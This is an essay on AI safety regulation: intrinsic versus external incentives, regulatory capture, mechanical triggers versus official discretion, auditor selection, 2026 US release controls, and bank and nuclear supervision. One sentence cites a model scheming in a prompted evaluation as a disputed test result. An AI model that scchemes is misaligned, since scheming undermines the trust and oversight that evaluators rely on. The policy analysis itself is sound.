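Test scores, subsidies and liability all give an AI developer outside reasons to work on safety. The argument for keeping such incentives weak depends on the developer also having reasons of its own, like the remodeller on a fixed wage who takes care because the homeowner asks. If outside incentives weaken those reasons, the developer could do less unmeasured safety work, even when that work doesn't compete with measured work for staff or time.

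### Where unrewarded safety work comes from

Developers do some safety work because their staff think it matters. Researchers who believe AI could be dangerous may study a strange result without being asked, or leave a company that ignores it. Founders who wanted to make AI safer can write that aim into a company's charter and hire people who share it. A reputation for care also helps a company recruit staff and win customers.

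A motive is intrinsic if someone does the work for its own sake. A company can't feel pride or guilt, but its decisions depend on people who can, and on rules that may remain after those people leave. In the multitask model, the source of the motive doesn't matter as long as the company does some unmeasured work without extra pay, but it does matter for predicting how the company will respond to a new law. A fine might change how engineers feel about their work, but this wouldn't weaken the motive of a company that is careful only to attract customers.

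Incentives "crowd out" a motive when they weaken it and "crowd in" a motive when they strengthen it. In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012) separate the effects of an incentive's mere presence from effects that grow with its size.

In the earlier worked example with two competing safety tasks, the developer's own motive was worth 1 per unit of work. The table shows what happens if a reward of 0.5 for measured work also changes that motive.

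| Reward | Developer's own motive | Measured work | Unmeasured work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1 (unchanged) | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 (crowding out) | 1.13 | 0.13 | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 (crowding in) | 1.67 | 0.67 | 2.33 |

If the reward weakens the developer's own motive for safety by more than a quarter, the developer does less safety work in total than it did with no reward. The reward would have to strengthen that motive by half to bring unmeasured safety work back to its original level.

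### Bad news and lost reputation

A reward can discourage people because of what they infer from it. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2003) models a principal, such as a manager or parent, who knows something the agent doesn't. A child who is promised a large reward for a task may conclude that the task is unpleasant, or that the parent doubts the child's ability. The reward then motivates the child only weakly at first and discourages the child in the long run.

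This argument applies less well to AI regulators, who usually know less about safety work than developers do, but they may know more about other companies. A careful developer could infer from a harsh new penalty that its rivals have been cheating, and might then feel foolish for holding back. It could also infer that officials have seen evidence of serious danger, which would give its staff more reason to be careful.

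Rewards can also make good deeds less impressive. Bénabou and Tirole show in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* that a reward casts doubt on people's motives for behaving well, which can reduce good behaviour overall.

Suppose four of ten developers want to be known for caring about safety, and a reputation that nobody doubts is worth $20 million to each. They earn it with a security project that costs each of them $18 million. Three others could do the project for $5 million each but don't value the reputation. If the government offers each developer a $6 million subsidy, those three join in. Observers know that only four of the seven developers now doing the project care about safety, so the reputation is worth four-sevenths as much, or $11.4 million. Even with the subsidy, the four careful developers would each lose $0.6 million, so they stop. The subsidy has reduced the number of developers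 doing the project from four to three. A $10 million subsidy could have been enough for all seven to do it.

Outside incentives can weaken a developer's own motive for safety only with work that outsiders see. A company earns no public credit for quietly investigating a fault, so a subsidy has none to take away. A legal minimum may even help careful developers stand out, because anything they visibly do beyond it is still voluntary.

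### The day-care fine

The best-known evidence of crowding out comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted how often parents collected their children late over 20 weeks in 1998. From week 5 to week 16, six randomly chosen centres charged 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of 10 minutes or more. The monthly fee was 1,400 shekels, and a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

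| Period | Late arrivals per week, six centres with the fine | Late arrivals per week, four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4 (before the fine) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8 (fine in force) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 9–16 (fine in force) | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| Weeks 17–20 (after the fine) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals more than doubled in the centres with the fine, and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say their data can't rule out either. The first is that parents learned from the fine that the worst penalty for lateness was small. Their contract hadn't specified a penalty, so they may have feared a severe one, such as losing their child's place. The second is that parents had seen the teachers' patience as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, and came to see it as a service they could buy.

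The first explanation could apply even to a company that doesn't care about safety for its own sake. Suppose a developer fears that a safety violation has a 1% chance of forcing it to withdraw a model worth $500 million, an expected loss of $5 million. If a new law sets a fine of $1 million and the developer concludes that nothing worse will happen, the law has made the violation cheaper. A regulator can avoid this by making clear that serious or repeated violations could still lead to an order to stop.

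The second explanation depends on the people in the company. An engineer who once argued that a launch was wrong might now lose that argument to a manager who has budgeted for the penalty.

The size of the fine also matters. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. In a related experiment, they paid people a flat 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test and promised some of them more for each correct answer. People offered a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worst, below even those offered nothing extra. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001), in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection*, found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when the fine or the chance of being caught rose. These drivers already knew that running a red light was a punishable offence, so a higher fine was less likely to change how they saw it.

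Later survey experiments described a day-care fine and a tax fine to people online and did not reproduce the Haifa result. Respondents said they would break the rules less often while a fine was in force, and there was little sign that the fine weakened their social motives. Survey answers are weaker evidence than parents' actual behaviour, but the original finding rests on six centres in one part of one city.

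### Control and distrust

Rules can also discourage people by suggesting that they aren't trusted. In a 2006 experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, one participant chose how much to do for a second, who could first impose a minimum. On average, the first did less when the second imposed a minimum than when the second didn't. Falk and Kosfeld called this effect the "hidden costs of control".

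The net effect depends on how many developers would have done more than the minimum anyway. Suppose six of ten developers would each voluntarily spend $10 million on safety work, and the other four would spend nothing. A legal minimum of $5 million makes those four spend $20 million in total. Overall spending then falls only if the other six cut their own by an average of more than about $3.3 million each.

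Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the experiment four times with 476 participants. They again found that control discouraged people, but usually too little to cancel much of its benefit. When they paid another 228 participants a flat fee whatever they chose, the discouragement outweighed the benefit. People with nothing at stake may therefore exaggerate how much control would discourage them, which is a reason for caution if AI researchers say in a survey that regulation would weaken their motivation. In other experiments, the effect disappeared when the minimum applied to both sides, and a minimum both sides had agreed to often did no harm.

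A law that applies to every large developer is also less insulting than a rule one person imposes on another. An inspector who treats a careful company as a suspect might be closer to the experiment's conditions.

### Evidence from organisations

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reviewed 50 experiments and found that crowding out was common and crowding in less so. Some effects outlasted the incentive. In one Swiss experiment, students who had faced rewards and penalties for their contributions to a shared fund gave 26% less after the scheme ended than students who had never been under it. The review also cites evidence that behaviour in such experiments can predict real conduct. Brazilian shrimp fishers who were more patient and cooperative in experiments cut larger holes in their traps, which let more young shrimp escape.

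But these are mostly studies of individuals making their own decisions, and many participants were students. In a company, lawyers, budgets and several layers of management come between a new penalty and the engineer whose motive it might weaken.

The review mentions a few cases closer to regulation. Norway introduced fines to shorten hospital stays, but stays became longer. In England, a policy that appealed to hospital managers' pride and shame was much more successful, although English hospitals have also gamed published targets. The Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days a year, and firefighters later claimed 13,431 sick days a year, up from 6,432. In the meantime, the commissioner had also cancelled their holiday bonuses, so the limit may not have been the only thing that angered them.

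In the electricity studies, by contrast, any crowding out was too weak to cancel the financial incentive to prevent outages, although it could still have affected work outside the quality schemes. Taken together, the evidence is too limited to predict how an AI company would respond, and it does not justify assuming a large effect.

### When law strengthens the motive

Law can also help people who already want to be careful. In a Japanese experiment that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe, students who faced no punishment themselves contributed more to a shared project when they knew that others would be punished for not contributing. The rule hadn't changed what these students stood to gain, so they apparently wanted to cooperate but feared being exploited. An AI company's leaders may similarly be willing to delay a launch if they know that the law will stop a rival from taking advantage.

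The effect of a rule can also depend on who makes it. In an experiment with 102 Swiss students, a mild penalty had no significant effect when the researchers imposed it, but participants complied much more when they had voted for it. The penalty may have worked better because participants learned from the vote that their peers disapproved of free riding. Letting developers help write safety rules might improve compliance for the same reason, but it would also give them an opportunity to weaken the rules.

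A modest penalty can also draw attention to a duty. In an Italian experiment, telling people they had an obligation to contribute worked better when a small financial incentive came with it, while a larger incentive added nothing. A regulator might therefore do better to explain why a safeguard matters and attach a moderate penalty than to publish only a list of fines.

A legal duty changes who has to justify a decision within a company. A security engineer who wants to postpone a launch would otherwise have to persuade managers to give up revenue, but under a legal duty the managers have to explain why they are willing to take a legal risk. Whistleblower protections, such as those in California's SB 53, strengthen the engineer's position further and cover problems that no test measures. In a bribery experiment with 180 British students, fewer of those playing officials took part in corruption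 when the citizens they dealt with could report them. Audits from above didn't reduce the number who demanded bribes, and those who still demanded them asked for larger ones.

However, a legal duty only to reach a pass mark can weaken an engineer's objections once the model has passed. The law is more likely to support careful staff if it protects their right to object than if it sets a point after which they have no grounds to object.

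### Choosing leaders who value unmeasured work

A company's motive also depends on who runs it. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, show why a board may want a manager who cares more than the board does about the badly measured part of the job.

In their model, a manager divides a budget between two activities and knows more than the board about what each can achieve. The manager's pay depends on an imperfect measure of each. The share of the budget that goes to activity 1 is:

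w = α + (b1·ε1 − b2·ε2)/c

Here α is the share the manager would choose without incentive pay, c is how much the manager dislikes departing from α, and b1 and b2 are the rates of pay for the two measures. Only the manager sees ε1 and ε2, which are how strongly spending moves each measure. Higher pay makes the manager use this knowledge, but to improve the measure rather than the true result. The board therefore pays more for the well-measured activity, which draws spending away from the other one. A manager biased towards the badly measured activity offsets this.

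Suppose activity 1 is safety research and activity 2 is product development, and the board wants to divide the budget equally. The correlation between what spending does to the measure and what it really achieves is 0.1 for safety and 0.9 for products. If all the standard deviations are 1, and the board and the manager find it equally costly to depart from the division they prefer, the model gives these results:

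| | Unbiased manager | Best manager |
|---|---|---|
| Share the manager prefers to spend on safety | 50% | 70% |
| Rate of pay for measured safety | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Rate of pay for measured product results | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Average share spent on safety | 37% | 50% |

The best manager's bias offsets the uneven pay on average, so the board gets the division of effort it wants. Choosing this manager raises the benefit of incentive pay by only about 9% in this example. Bias is useful only if one activity is measured better than the other. According to Chaigneau's earlier paper, an unbiased manager is better if the manager knows nothing that the board doesn't.

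An AI company that gives a safety-minded chief executive a large shareholding may therefore be sincere about safety. The model also suggests that a regulator could reward test scores more strongly if developers had such leaders. This doesn't hold in the earlier two-task example, where a stronger motive for unmeasured work doesn't change the best reward because each unit of that work the developer drops does the public the same harm. Chaigneau and colleagues instead assume that the loss grows faster as spending moves further from the ideal. If unmeasured safety work is like this, losing the last few security engineers does more harm than losing the first few. A developer with safety-minded leaders could then drop some of this work with less harm, because it would be doing more of it to begin with.

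A regulator can't appoint those leaders. A law could require each large developer to have a safety director whom the chief executive can't dismiss alone. But in the model, the person who divides the budget must have the bias, so a director who only writes reports would have little effect.

Boards may also prefer a leader who is biased towards capability. The model assumes that the board values both activities, but a board that answers to investors may value safety only as far as it protects profits. Chaigneau and colleagues mention Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg as leaders whom people see as putting technological ambition ahead of shareholder value. Ambitious research, like safety work, is hard to measure, so the same reasoning could lead an AI company to choose such a leader.

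Bias is also hard to verify. The main model assumes that boards can see what managers care about. In an extension where they can't, managers signal their preferences through actions that require sacrifice, such as past decisions, donations and volunteer work, and under some conditions they exaggerate those preferences. A regulator judging an AI executive's sincerity could learn more from launches the executive delayed at real expense than from speeches about risk.

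Even a sincere motive may not be strong enough to withstand competition. In the earlier three-task example, with no reward for measured safety, if the market return on capability rose from 1 to 3, the developer's own motive would have to double to keep its unmeasured safety work going. Leaders can also change their minds or lose their jobs, and companies can withdraw voluntary promises, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. A charter can make it harder for investors to replace a careful chief executive, but it can't stop customers from choosing a rival that releases models sooner.

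## Mechanical triggers against official discretion

A regulator can choose how its own officials make decisions, even though it can't choose who runs an AI company. In the opening example, a company's model scored 84 when the law required 90. Under a mechanical trigger, the company can't release the model, no matter how good its security is or how well its executives know the officials. If officials decide case by case, they can give the company credit for its security, or they can let the model through as a favour.

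Developers can game a mechanical trigger, but they can't lobby over individual cases, because the legislature fixed the consequence before anyone knew whose model would fail. An official can investigate whether a score is inflated and ask about work that no test covers. But officials may come to serve the companies they oversee, which economists call capture. They may also make mistakes, or be too cautious because they will be blamed if a model they approve causes a disaster, while few people will notice the benefits lost when a model isn't released.

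### What a company will pay for silence

Laffont and Tirole modelled regulatory capture in their 1991 paper *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*. In the model, Congress relies on an agency to supervise a monopoly whose underlying cost is either low or high. The agency sometimes obtains proof of the true cost and sometimes learns nothing. It can hide proof but can't forge it, so a captured agency helps the monopoly by claiming to have learned nothing.

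In the earlier example, a fixed price left a low-cost company with an extra $40 million. Proof of the low cost would let Congress take that money away, so the company would pay up to $40 million to keep an official from disclosing it. The official usually gets less value than the company gives up, since he can't openly take cash and may have to settle for a well-paid job later. If half the value is lost, the official gains at most $20 million by staying silent, and Congress has to offer at least that much for disclosure.

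Congress can also make silence less valuable. If the company bears only half its costs, a low-cost company's advantage falls to $20 million and the necessary reward falls to $10 million. But managers then have less reason to cut costs. In the model, Congress deters every bribe, so capture does its damage by weakening this incentive.

The same reasoning supports rules, because an official whose report changes nothing has no influence to sell. If favours reached the official at full value, Congress would have to pay the official the whole $40 million that the report saved, so it would do just as well to ignore the agency.

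An evaluator might find a hidden fault in an AI model worth $500 million to its developer. The developer could reward the evaluator's silence with next year's contract or continued access to its models. If the finding led only to a short delay, the developer would gain less from silence, but it would also have less reason to prevent the fault. A pass mark doesn't remove the problem, because whoever runs the test can still hide a bad result.

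### Honest officials with the wrong priorities

An official can misdirect a developer's work without taking favours. *Biased Supervision* (Delfgaauw and Souverijn, 2014) studies a supervisor who cares more about some tasks than the principal does. In its example, a store manager values good service because she is active in the local community, while the chain's headquarters sees only sales. Staff neglect service when their bonus depends on sales, and neglect sales when it depends on her opinion.

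In the model, two tasks are equally valuable. A score gives them weights of φ and 1 − φ, and with probability 1 − q the agent can fake it. The supervisor gives the tasks weights of η and 1 − η, and observes the agent's work with probability p. The principal's shares of the ideal gain are:

Score alone: q / (2·(φ² + (1 − φ)²))

Supervisor alone: p / (2·(η² + (1 − η)²))

The two formulas are the same, so a biased supervisor does as much harm as a score that is equally biased and reliable. If either one puts 80% of the weight on one task and works 80% of the time, the principal gets 59% of the ideal.

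Using both the score and the supervisor can do much better. Suppose the agent earns its bonus only if it meets a target on the score and satisfies the supervisor. With the same numbers as before, if the score favours one task and the supervisor favours the other, the agent balances its work and the principal gets 96% of the ideal. Because the agent must also meet the target, the supervisor can't demand too much of her favourite task. Her demands also keep the agent from working only for the score.

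This remedy fails if the supervisor is biased in the same direction as the score, but more strongly. The principal can then do no better than the mix of work that the score rewards. With two scores, the principal could correct the mix by putting a negative weight on the more biased one. It can't do this with a supervisor, who could threaten to write a good report if good reports reduced the agent's pay. The remedy also fails if the supervisor sees too little of the agent's work, because the agent then meets the target in whatever way takes the least effort, or if the score is so easy to fake that the supervisor can ignore it.

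Choosing a supervisor involves a similar tradeoff, because a specialist sees more than a generalist but may have stronger preferences. Delfgaauw and Souverijn cite research which found that reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health judged proposals in their own field more accurately but also favoured them. In the model, a specialist who puts 80% of the weight on one task is a better choice than an unbiased generalist only if the specialist is at least 36% more likely to observe the work. A smaller advantage is enough if a reliable score puts more weight on the other task. Former AI company researchers could therefore make good officials if a test counterbalanced their preferences.

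The model rules out side payments. If a developer could buy a good opinion from a supervisor, and no one could prove that opinion right or wrong, the developer would have no reason to do the work.

### How much capture discretion can survive

The earlier example of a distorted score allows a rough comparison. The two tasks were worth f = (1, 3) to the public, and the score weighted them (3, 1). Suppose an honest official weights them (2, 2), which still undervalues the second task, but by much less than the score does. Suppose also that a captured official weights them (2, 0), rewarding only the work the developer finds convenient.

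| Who decides | Weights | Work done at the best strength of reward | Share of the ideal gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | (3, 1) | 1.8 and 0.6 | 36% |
| Honest official | (2, 2) | 2 and 2 | 80% |
| Captured official | (2, 0) | 1 and 0 | 10% |

If c is the probability of capture, discretion achieves an average of 80 − 70c per cent of the ideal. This is more than 36 per cent as long as c is below about 0.63.

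This estimate is generous because it assumes the government can halve the reward when the official is captured. If the government has to set one reward strength without knowing which kind of official it has, the limit is about 58%. If there is also a 20% chance that the official is too timid to reward anything, the limit falls from 63% to 40%.

Companies can also capture a rule when the legislature writes it. If there is a 30% chance that lobbyists get the second task dropped from the score, so that the rule achieves only 10%, the rule's average falls to 28%. Discretion then does better unless the chance that the official is captured exceeds 74%. Lobbying over a rule usually happens where rivals and advocacy groups can respond, which favours rules. But a bad rule may outlast a captured official, because a legislature may leave it in place for decades.

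The chance of capture rises with the value of each decision, so an official who can block a $500 million release is a more attractive target than one who can order another month of testing.

### Rules that stop fitting their purpose

A legal rule can fail even without regulatory capture or cheating. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* uses the term "governance misspecification" for rules that rely on proxies that don't match their purpose. Such a rule may cover too much, too little, or both. Some mismatch is worth accepting to make a rule workable. For example, a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit is much easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely.

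The mismatch tends to grow when technology changes. In 1991, US export controls defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. As ordinary computers improved, the government raised the threshold to 1.5 billion in 1994 and 7 billion in 1996. It raised the threshold three more times in 2000, to 85 billion, more than 400 times the original figure. By then, buyers could link cheaper machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, but controls of this kind stayed in force until 2006.

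AI rules based on computing power, such as the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations, face the same risk. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a simple image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5. As training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold will miss capable models, and as computing gets cheaper, it may also cover models that pose little danger.

Officials can sometimes fix a rule quickly. After the US restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, the chipmaker Nvidia designed versions that fell just within the limits. A year later the Commerce Department restricted those too, and the new rule took effect in less than a week. The department used its discretion to change the rule but still applied it mechanically, so no company's case depended on an official's opinion. But a company with a product near the limits still had a strong reason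 to lobby over where the department set them next.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends that laws state their purpose and require regular reviews of whether their rules still serve that purpose. Both measures require few resources, but the article concedes that there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work, and that US agencies often treat reviews as a formality.

### Evidence from factories and nursing homes

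In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting factories had to hire outside auditors to measure their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement on 473 plants and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other staff measured emissions again at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

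Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but 59% did according to independent measurements. Under the new one, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and plants cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Because the experiment changed several things together, it can't separate the effects of random assignment, the source of the money and the repeat measurements.

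*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four researchers, reports an experiment with Gujarat's environmental regulator, whose inspectors normally chose which plants to visit. The experiment roughly doubled the number of inspections for a random half of 960 plants, and the extra inspections were assigned at random. Compliance rose only slightly, apparently because the random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the ones inspectors chose.

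The researchers fitted a model to these results and estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number chosen at random. Half the plants received less than one visit a year, while those officials expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Any favouritism among inspectors evidently did not cancel the value of their knowledge. But their information about pollution was poor, and better monitoring would have helped.

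These results are consistent, because officials used their freedom to decide where to inspect, while factories used theirs to choose lenient auditors. The 2018 study provides less evidence on whether officials should also decide the penalty, since a company has more to gain from influencing that decision.

Detailed rules can lead to less consistent decisions than broad standards, even though consistency is the minimum benefit their supporters expect. John and Valerie Braithwaite's *The Politics of Legalism* (1995) compared nursing home inspections in the US, where inspectors applied more than 500 federal rules, with those in Australia, where they applied 31 broad standards, such as whether a home had a homelike environment. The Australian ratings were more consistent. American inspectors couldn't check every rule, so each concentrated on a different selection. The Australians could discuss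 all 31 standards and reach a shared view of each.

The comparison between the two countries weakens the claim that a long list of precise AI tests would make a regulator predictable. If officials have time to consider only some of the results, they will use discretion in choosing which ones, without admitting it. But the countries differed in more than the number of rules, and inspectors can agree with one another and still be wrong.

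### The US release controls of 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). An executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In early November, according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

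This discretion had no published criteria, but it allowed the government to act within days, when no law had a trigger that would have stopped a release. If officials had good evidence of danger, a fixed rule might have left them unable to act on it.

But outsiders can't check whether the evidence was good, and other developers can't learn from the decision. In the multitask model, an incentive changes an agent's work only if the agent has some idea of what the principal rewards. Because nineteen days without its best models is so expensive, a developer that doesn't know whether officials care most about security, test results or something else may profit more from winning over the officials than from improving its work.

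According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's approach by requiring approval before release. Any improvement would depend largely on the regulator having to publish its criteria and defend its decisions.

### Who picks and pays the auditors

In late September, President Trump and AI executives also signed a voluntary accord that included independent audits, as The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

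On 3 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to dates for putting oversight measures in place. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House announced that each company would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" and form an internal monitoring team by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each would have minimum standards for its internal controls, and an independent committee of its board would aim to meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

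If the companies choose and pay these auditors, they will repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Suppose an auditor makes $1 million a year in profit from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If a critical report would end the contract, honesty would cost the auditor $5 million. With a one-in-ten chance that someone repeats the audit, the penalty for a false report would have to exceed $50 million to deter one. If a public body assigned the auditor and paid it from a common fund, a critical report would cost the auditor nothing, and a small penalty would be enough.

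In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies ask for mandatory, independent audits, because companies decide how far voluntary commitments go. Making audits mandatory wouldn't be enough by itself, since Gujarat's audits were mandatory too.

Among the bills in Congress, the SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators do the testing, while Hashim and colleagues report that the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would both rely on independent verification organizations. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, an assessor could lose its licence for poor work, a threat similar to the one posed by Gujarat's repeat measurements. But each developer could still hire the most lenient licensed assessor, so Congress could improve the bill by having the regulator assign assessors.

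Assigning auditors at random is harder in AI than in pollution control. Few organisations can test the most advanced models, and developers have good reason to worry about outsiders handling their weights and trade secrets. The regulator could approve a small panel of auditors in advance and let each developer reject one member. Repeat checks would also be less conclusive. A second team can measure a chimney's emissions again or rerun a test on a saved copy of a model, but it can't establish whether an auditor's overall judgment of a company's caution was correct.

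Auditors can have other interests to protect. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht points out that many prominent evaluators share funders with organisations that lobby for laws requiring evaluations. Leicht also argues that alarming findings attract the most attention, and that developers can welcome them as evidence of how capable their models are. An evaluator could therefore lean towards alarm as well as leniency. Leicht proposes separating commercial evaluators, which would have no policy role, from the government institutes or civil society groups that would hire and direct them. That would remove some conflicts of interest, as long as the evaluators didn't also depend on developers for other business.

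### Combining triggers with judgment

A trigger could open a review instead of deciding the outcome. Suppose a score below 90 leads to a review, which delays the model by a month and costs the developer $40 million, and officials refuse a fifth of the models they review. If permission is worth $500 million, failing the test costs a developer $140 million on average. For a developer expecting to score 90, one more point is worth about $27 million, compared with $96 million when the pass mark decides the outcome. This weakens the incentive to game the test. It also removes the power that a company would most like to buy from officials, which is the power to ignore a bad result quietly.

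Developers whose models passed would still have no reason to impress the reviewers. The regulator could correct this by also reviewing a random tenth of passing models. If officials would refuse any model from a company with poor security, neglecting security would cost a developer whose model passed $50 million on average.

Reviews also suit measures whose meaning is disputable. Leicht observes that when a model schemes in a test that prompted it to, safety advocates see a dangerous ability, while critics see a contrived example. The two sides would struggle to agree on what score should block a release, but they might agree on what score warrants an explanation. Leicht also warns that people get used to ignoring worrying results when those results lead to no action, and wants evaluations to end in a clear recommendation. A compulsory review would at least require someone to respond to the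 results.

A stricter law could presume that a low-scoring model is unsafe unless its developer proves otherwise. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the company gains when the agency claims to know nothing, because Congress then lets the company keep its extra profit. Under a presumption against release, the company loses if nobody presents evidence, so it gains less from an official's silence. But it will present only favourable evidence, and a large company can afford more of that than a small one. The opposite presumption, that a high-scoring model is safe unless officials prove otherwise, protects developers from arbitrary refusals but restores much of the pass mark's distortion, because a timid official will rarely challenge a score of 95.

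A rule could also require officials to publish their reasons whenever they depart from the score. Journalists, rivals and courts could then see whether the exceptions favoured one company. With only a few major releases a year, a pattern might take several years to emerge, and officials would have to withhold some details for security. The rule could also lead officials to follow the score more mechanically, because only departures would need an explanation. Requiring reasons for every decision, including those that agree with the score, would avoid this.

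Several evaluators are harder to capture than one. Suppose each of three evaluators has an independent 30% chance of being captured, and an honest evaluator wrongly objects to a safe model 10% of the time.

| What stops a release | Chance that capture can keep a dangerous model's faults quiet | Chance that three honest evaluators stop a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator, acting alone | 30% | 10% |
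| Any one of three objects | 2.7% | 27% |
| At least two of three object | 22% | 2.8% |

The middle rule protects best against capture but stops many safe models, so it would work better as a trigger for review than as a veto. The figures also depend on the evaluators being independent of one another. If they share funders, former employers or a need for the same developer's goodwill, they may all stay silent, and the 2.7% could then be closer to 30%. Adding one evaluator with a different source of income would help a regulator more than adding several of the same kind.

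## Supervision by judgment in banking, nuclear power and aviation

The officials who supervise banks, nuclear plants and aircraft makers have long combined indicators with their own judgment. In all three industries, they have caught problems that no indicator revealed. They have also missed serious problems, or found them and failed to act in time.

### Banking

Under the CAMELS system, US examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They also give an overall rating, which doesn't have to be the average of the six. The ratings are confidential, but a poor one makes deposit insurance more expensive and can stop the bank from buying other banks. A bank can therefore face these consequences for bad management while it is still profitable.

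The UK relies on judgment more openly. Before the 2008 financial crisis, its regulator mainly checked whether banks had suitable systems and procedures, and paid too little attention to whether their business was sound. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which took over in 2013, asks supervisors to judge what could go wrong. They place each bank in one of five stages based on how close it is to failing. At each higher stage, they consider stronger measures, such as limiting the bank's dividends or lending. The stages push hesitant supervisors to act but let them choose the action. The stages' effect is hard to isolate because UK banks also had to hold much more capital after the crisis.

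A more mechanical approach bases each bank's required capital on a risk model. From 2007, German banks could use their own models, so a loan with a lower predicted chance of default needed less capital. Banks switched to this method one group of loans at a time, so Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig could compare loans under the old and new rules. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, they found that actual default rates exceeded the models' predictions by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. If a model predicted 10 defaults in 1,000 loans, for example, 15 to 20 would default. The banks charged more interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk, and they underreported risk more when they had more to gain. Supervisors had to approve each model before a bank could use it, but this did not prevent the gaming.

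Judgment also varies with the official. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered US banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, used this rotation to compare how the two groups rated the same banks. Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors. More banks failed where state supervisors were more lenient. The paper attributed the difference in ratings partly to the weight that state officials gave to the local economy and partly to their resources. It found no support for the idea that state officials were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks.

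Supervisors can find a bank's problems without getting them fixed, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, and the bank failed the next day. At that point, its supervisors at the Fed had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. In 2022, when the bank's model indicated that it was breaching its limits on interest-rate risk, the bank changed the model's assumptions instead of reducing the risk.

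The Fed's review, led by Michael Barr, concluded that supervisors hadn't understood how serious the bank's problems were and hadn't made it fix the ones they did understand. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, also found that regulators had been too slow to escalate.

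Michelle Bowman, who became the Fed's head of bank supervision in June 2025, concluded instead that paperwork and procedure had distracted examiners from basic financial risks. Later that year, the Fed told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. It also changed its ratings for large banks, which cover capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. Previously, a bank with one failing grade lost its "well managed" status and faced restrictions on acquisitions. Under the new rule, a bank can usually keep that status with one failing grade, unless the grade is the lowest available. SVB's failing grade for governance in August 2022 would not, on its own, have restricted it under this rule. The Fed also planned to cut its supervision staff in Washington by about 30% by the end of 2026.

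Bowman's approach could help examiners notice another bank like SVB, which failed because of financial risks that were fairly easy to calculate. But it weakens supervision as a guard against bad management that hasn't yet affected a bank's finances. Management quality is the banking counterpart of unmeasured safety work, and a regulator that waits for bad management to show up in the accounts gives up much of the advantage of using judgment.

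### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) moved away from subjective ratings in 2000. For most of the previous two decades, its staff had graded plants from 1 to 3 in areas such as operations and maintenance, usually every one to two years. Senior managers also met to decide which plants needed closer attention. Companies complained that the grades were inconsistent and hard to predict, while GAO reported in 1997 that the agency was too slow to make weak plants fix known problems. In 1998, senators threatened to cut the NRC's budget.

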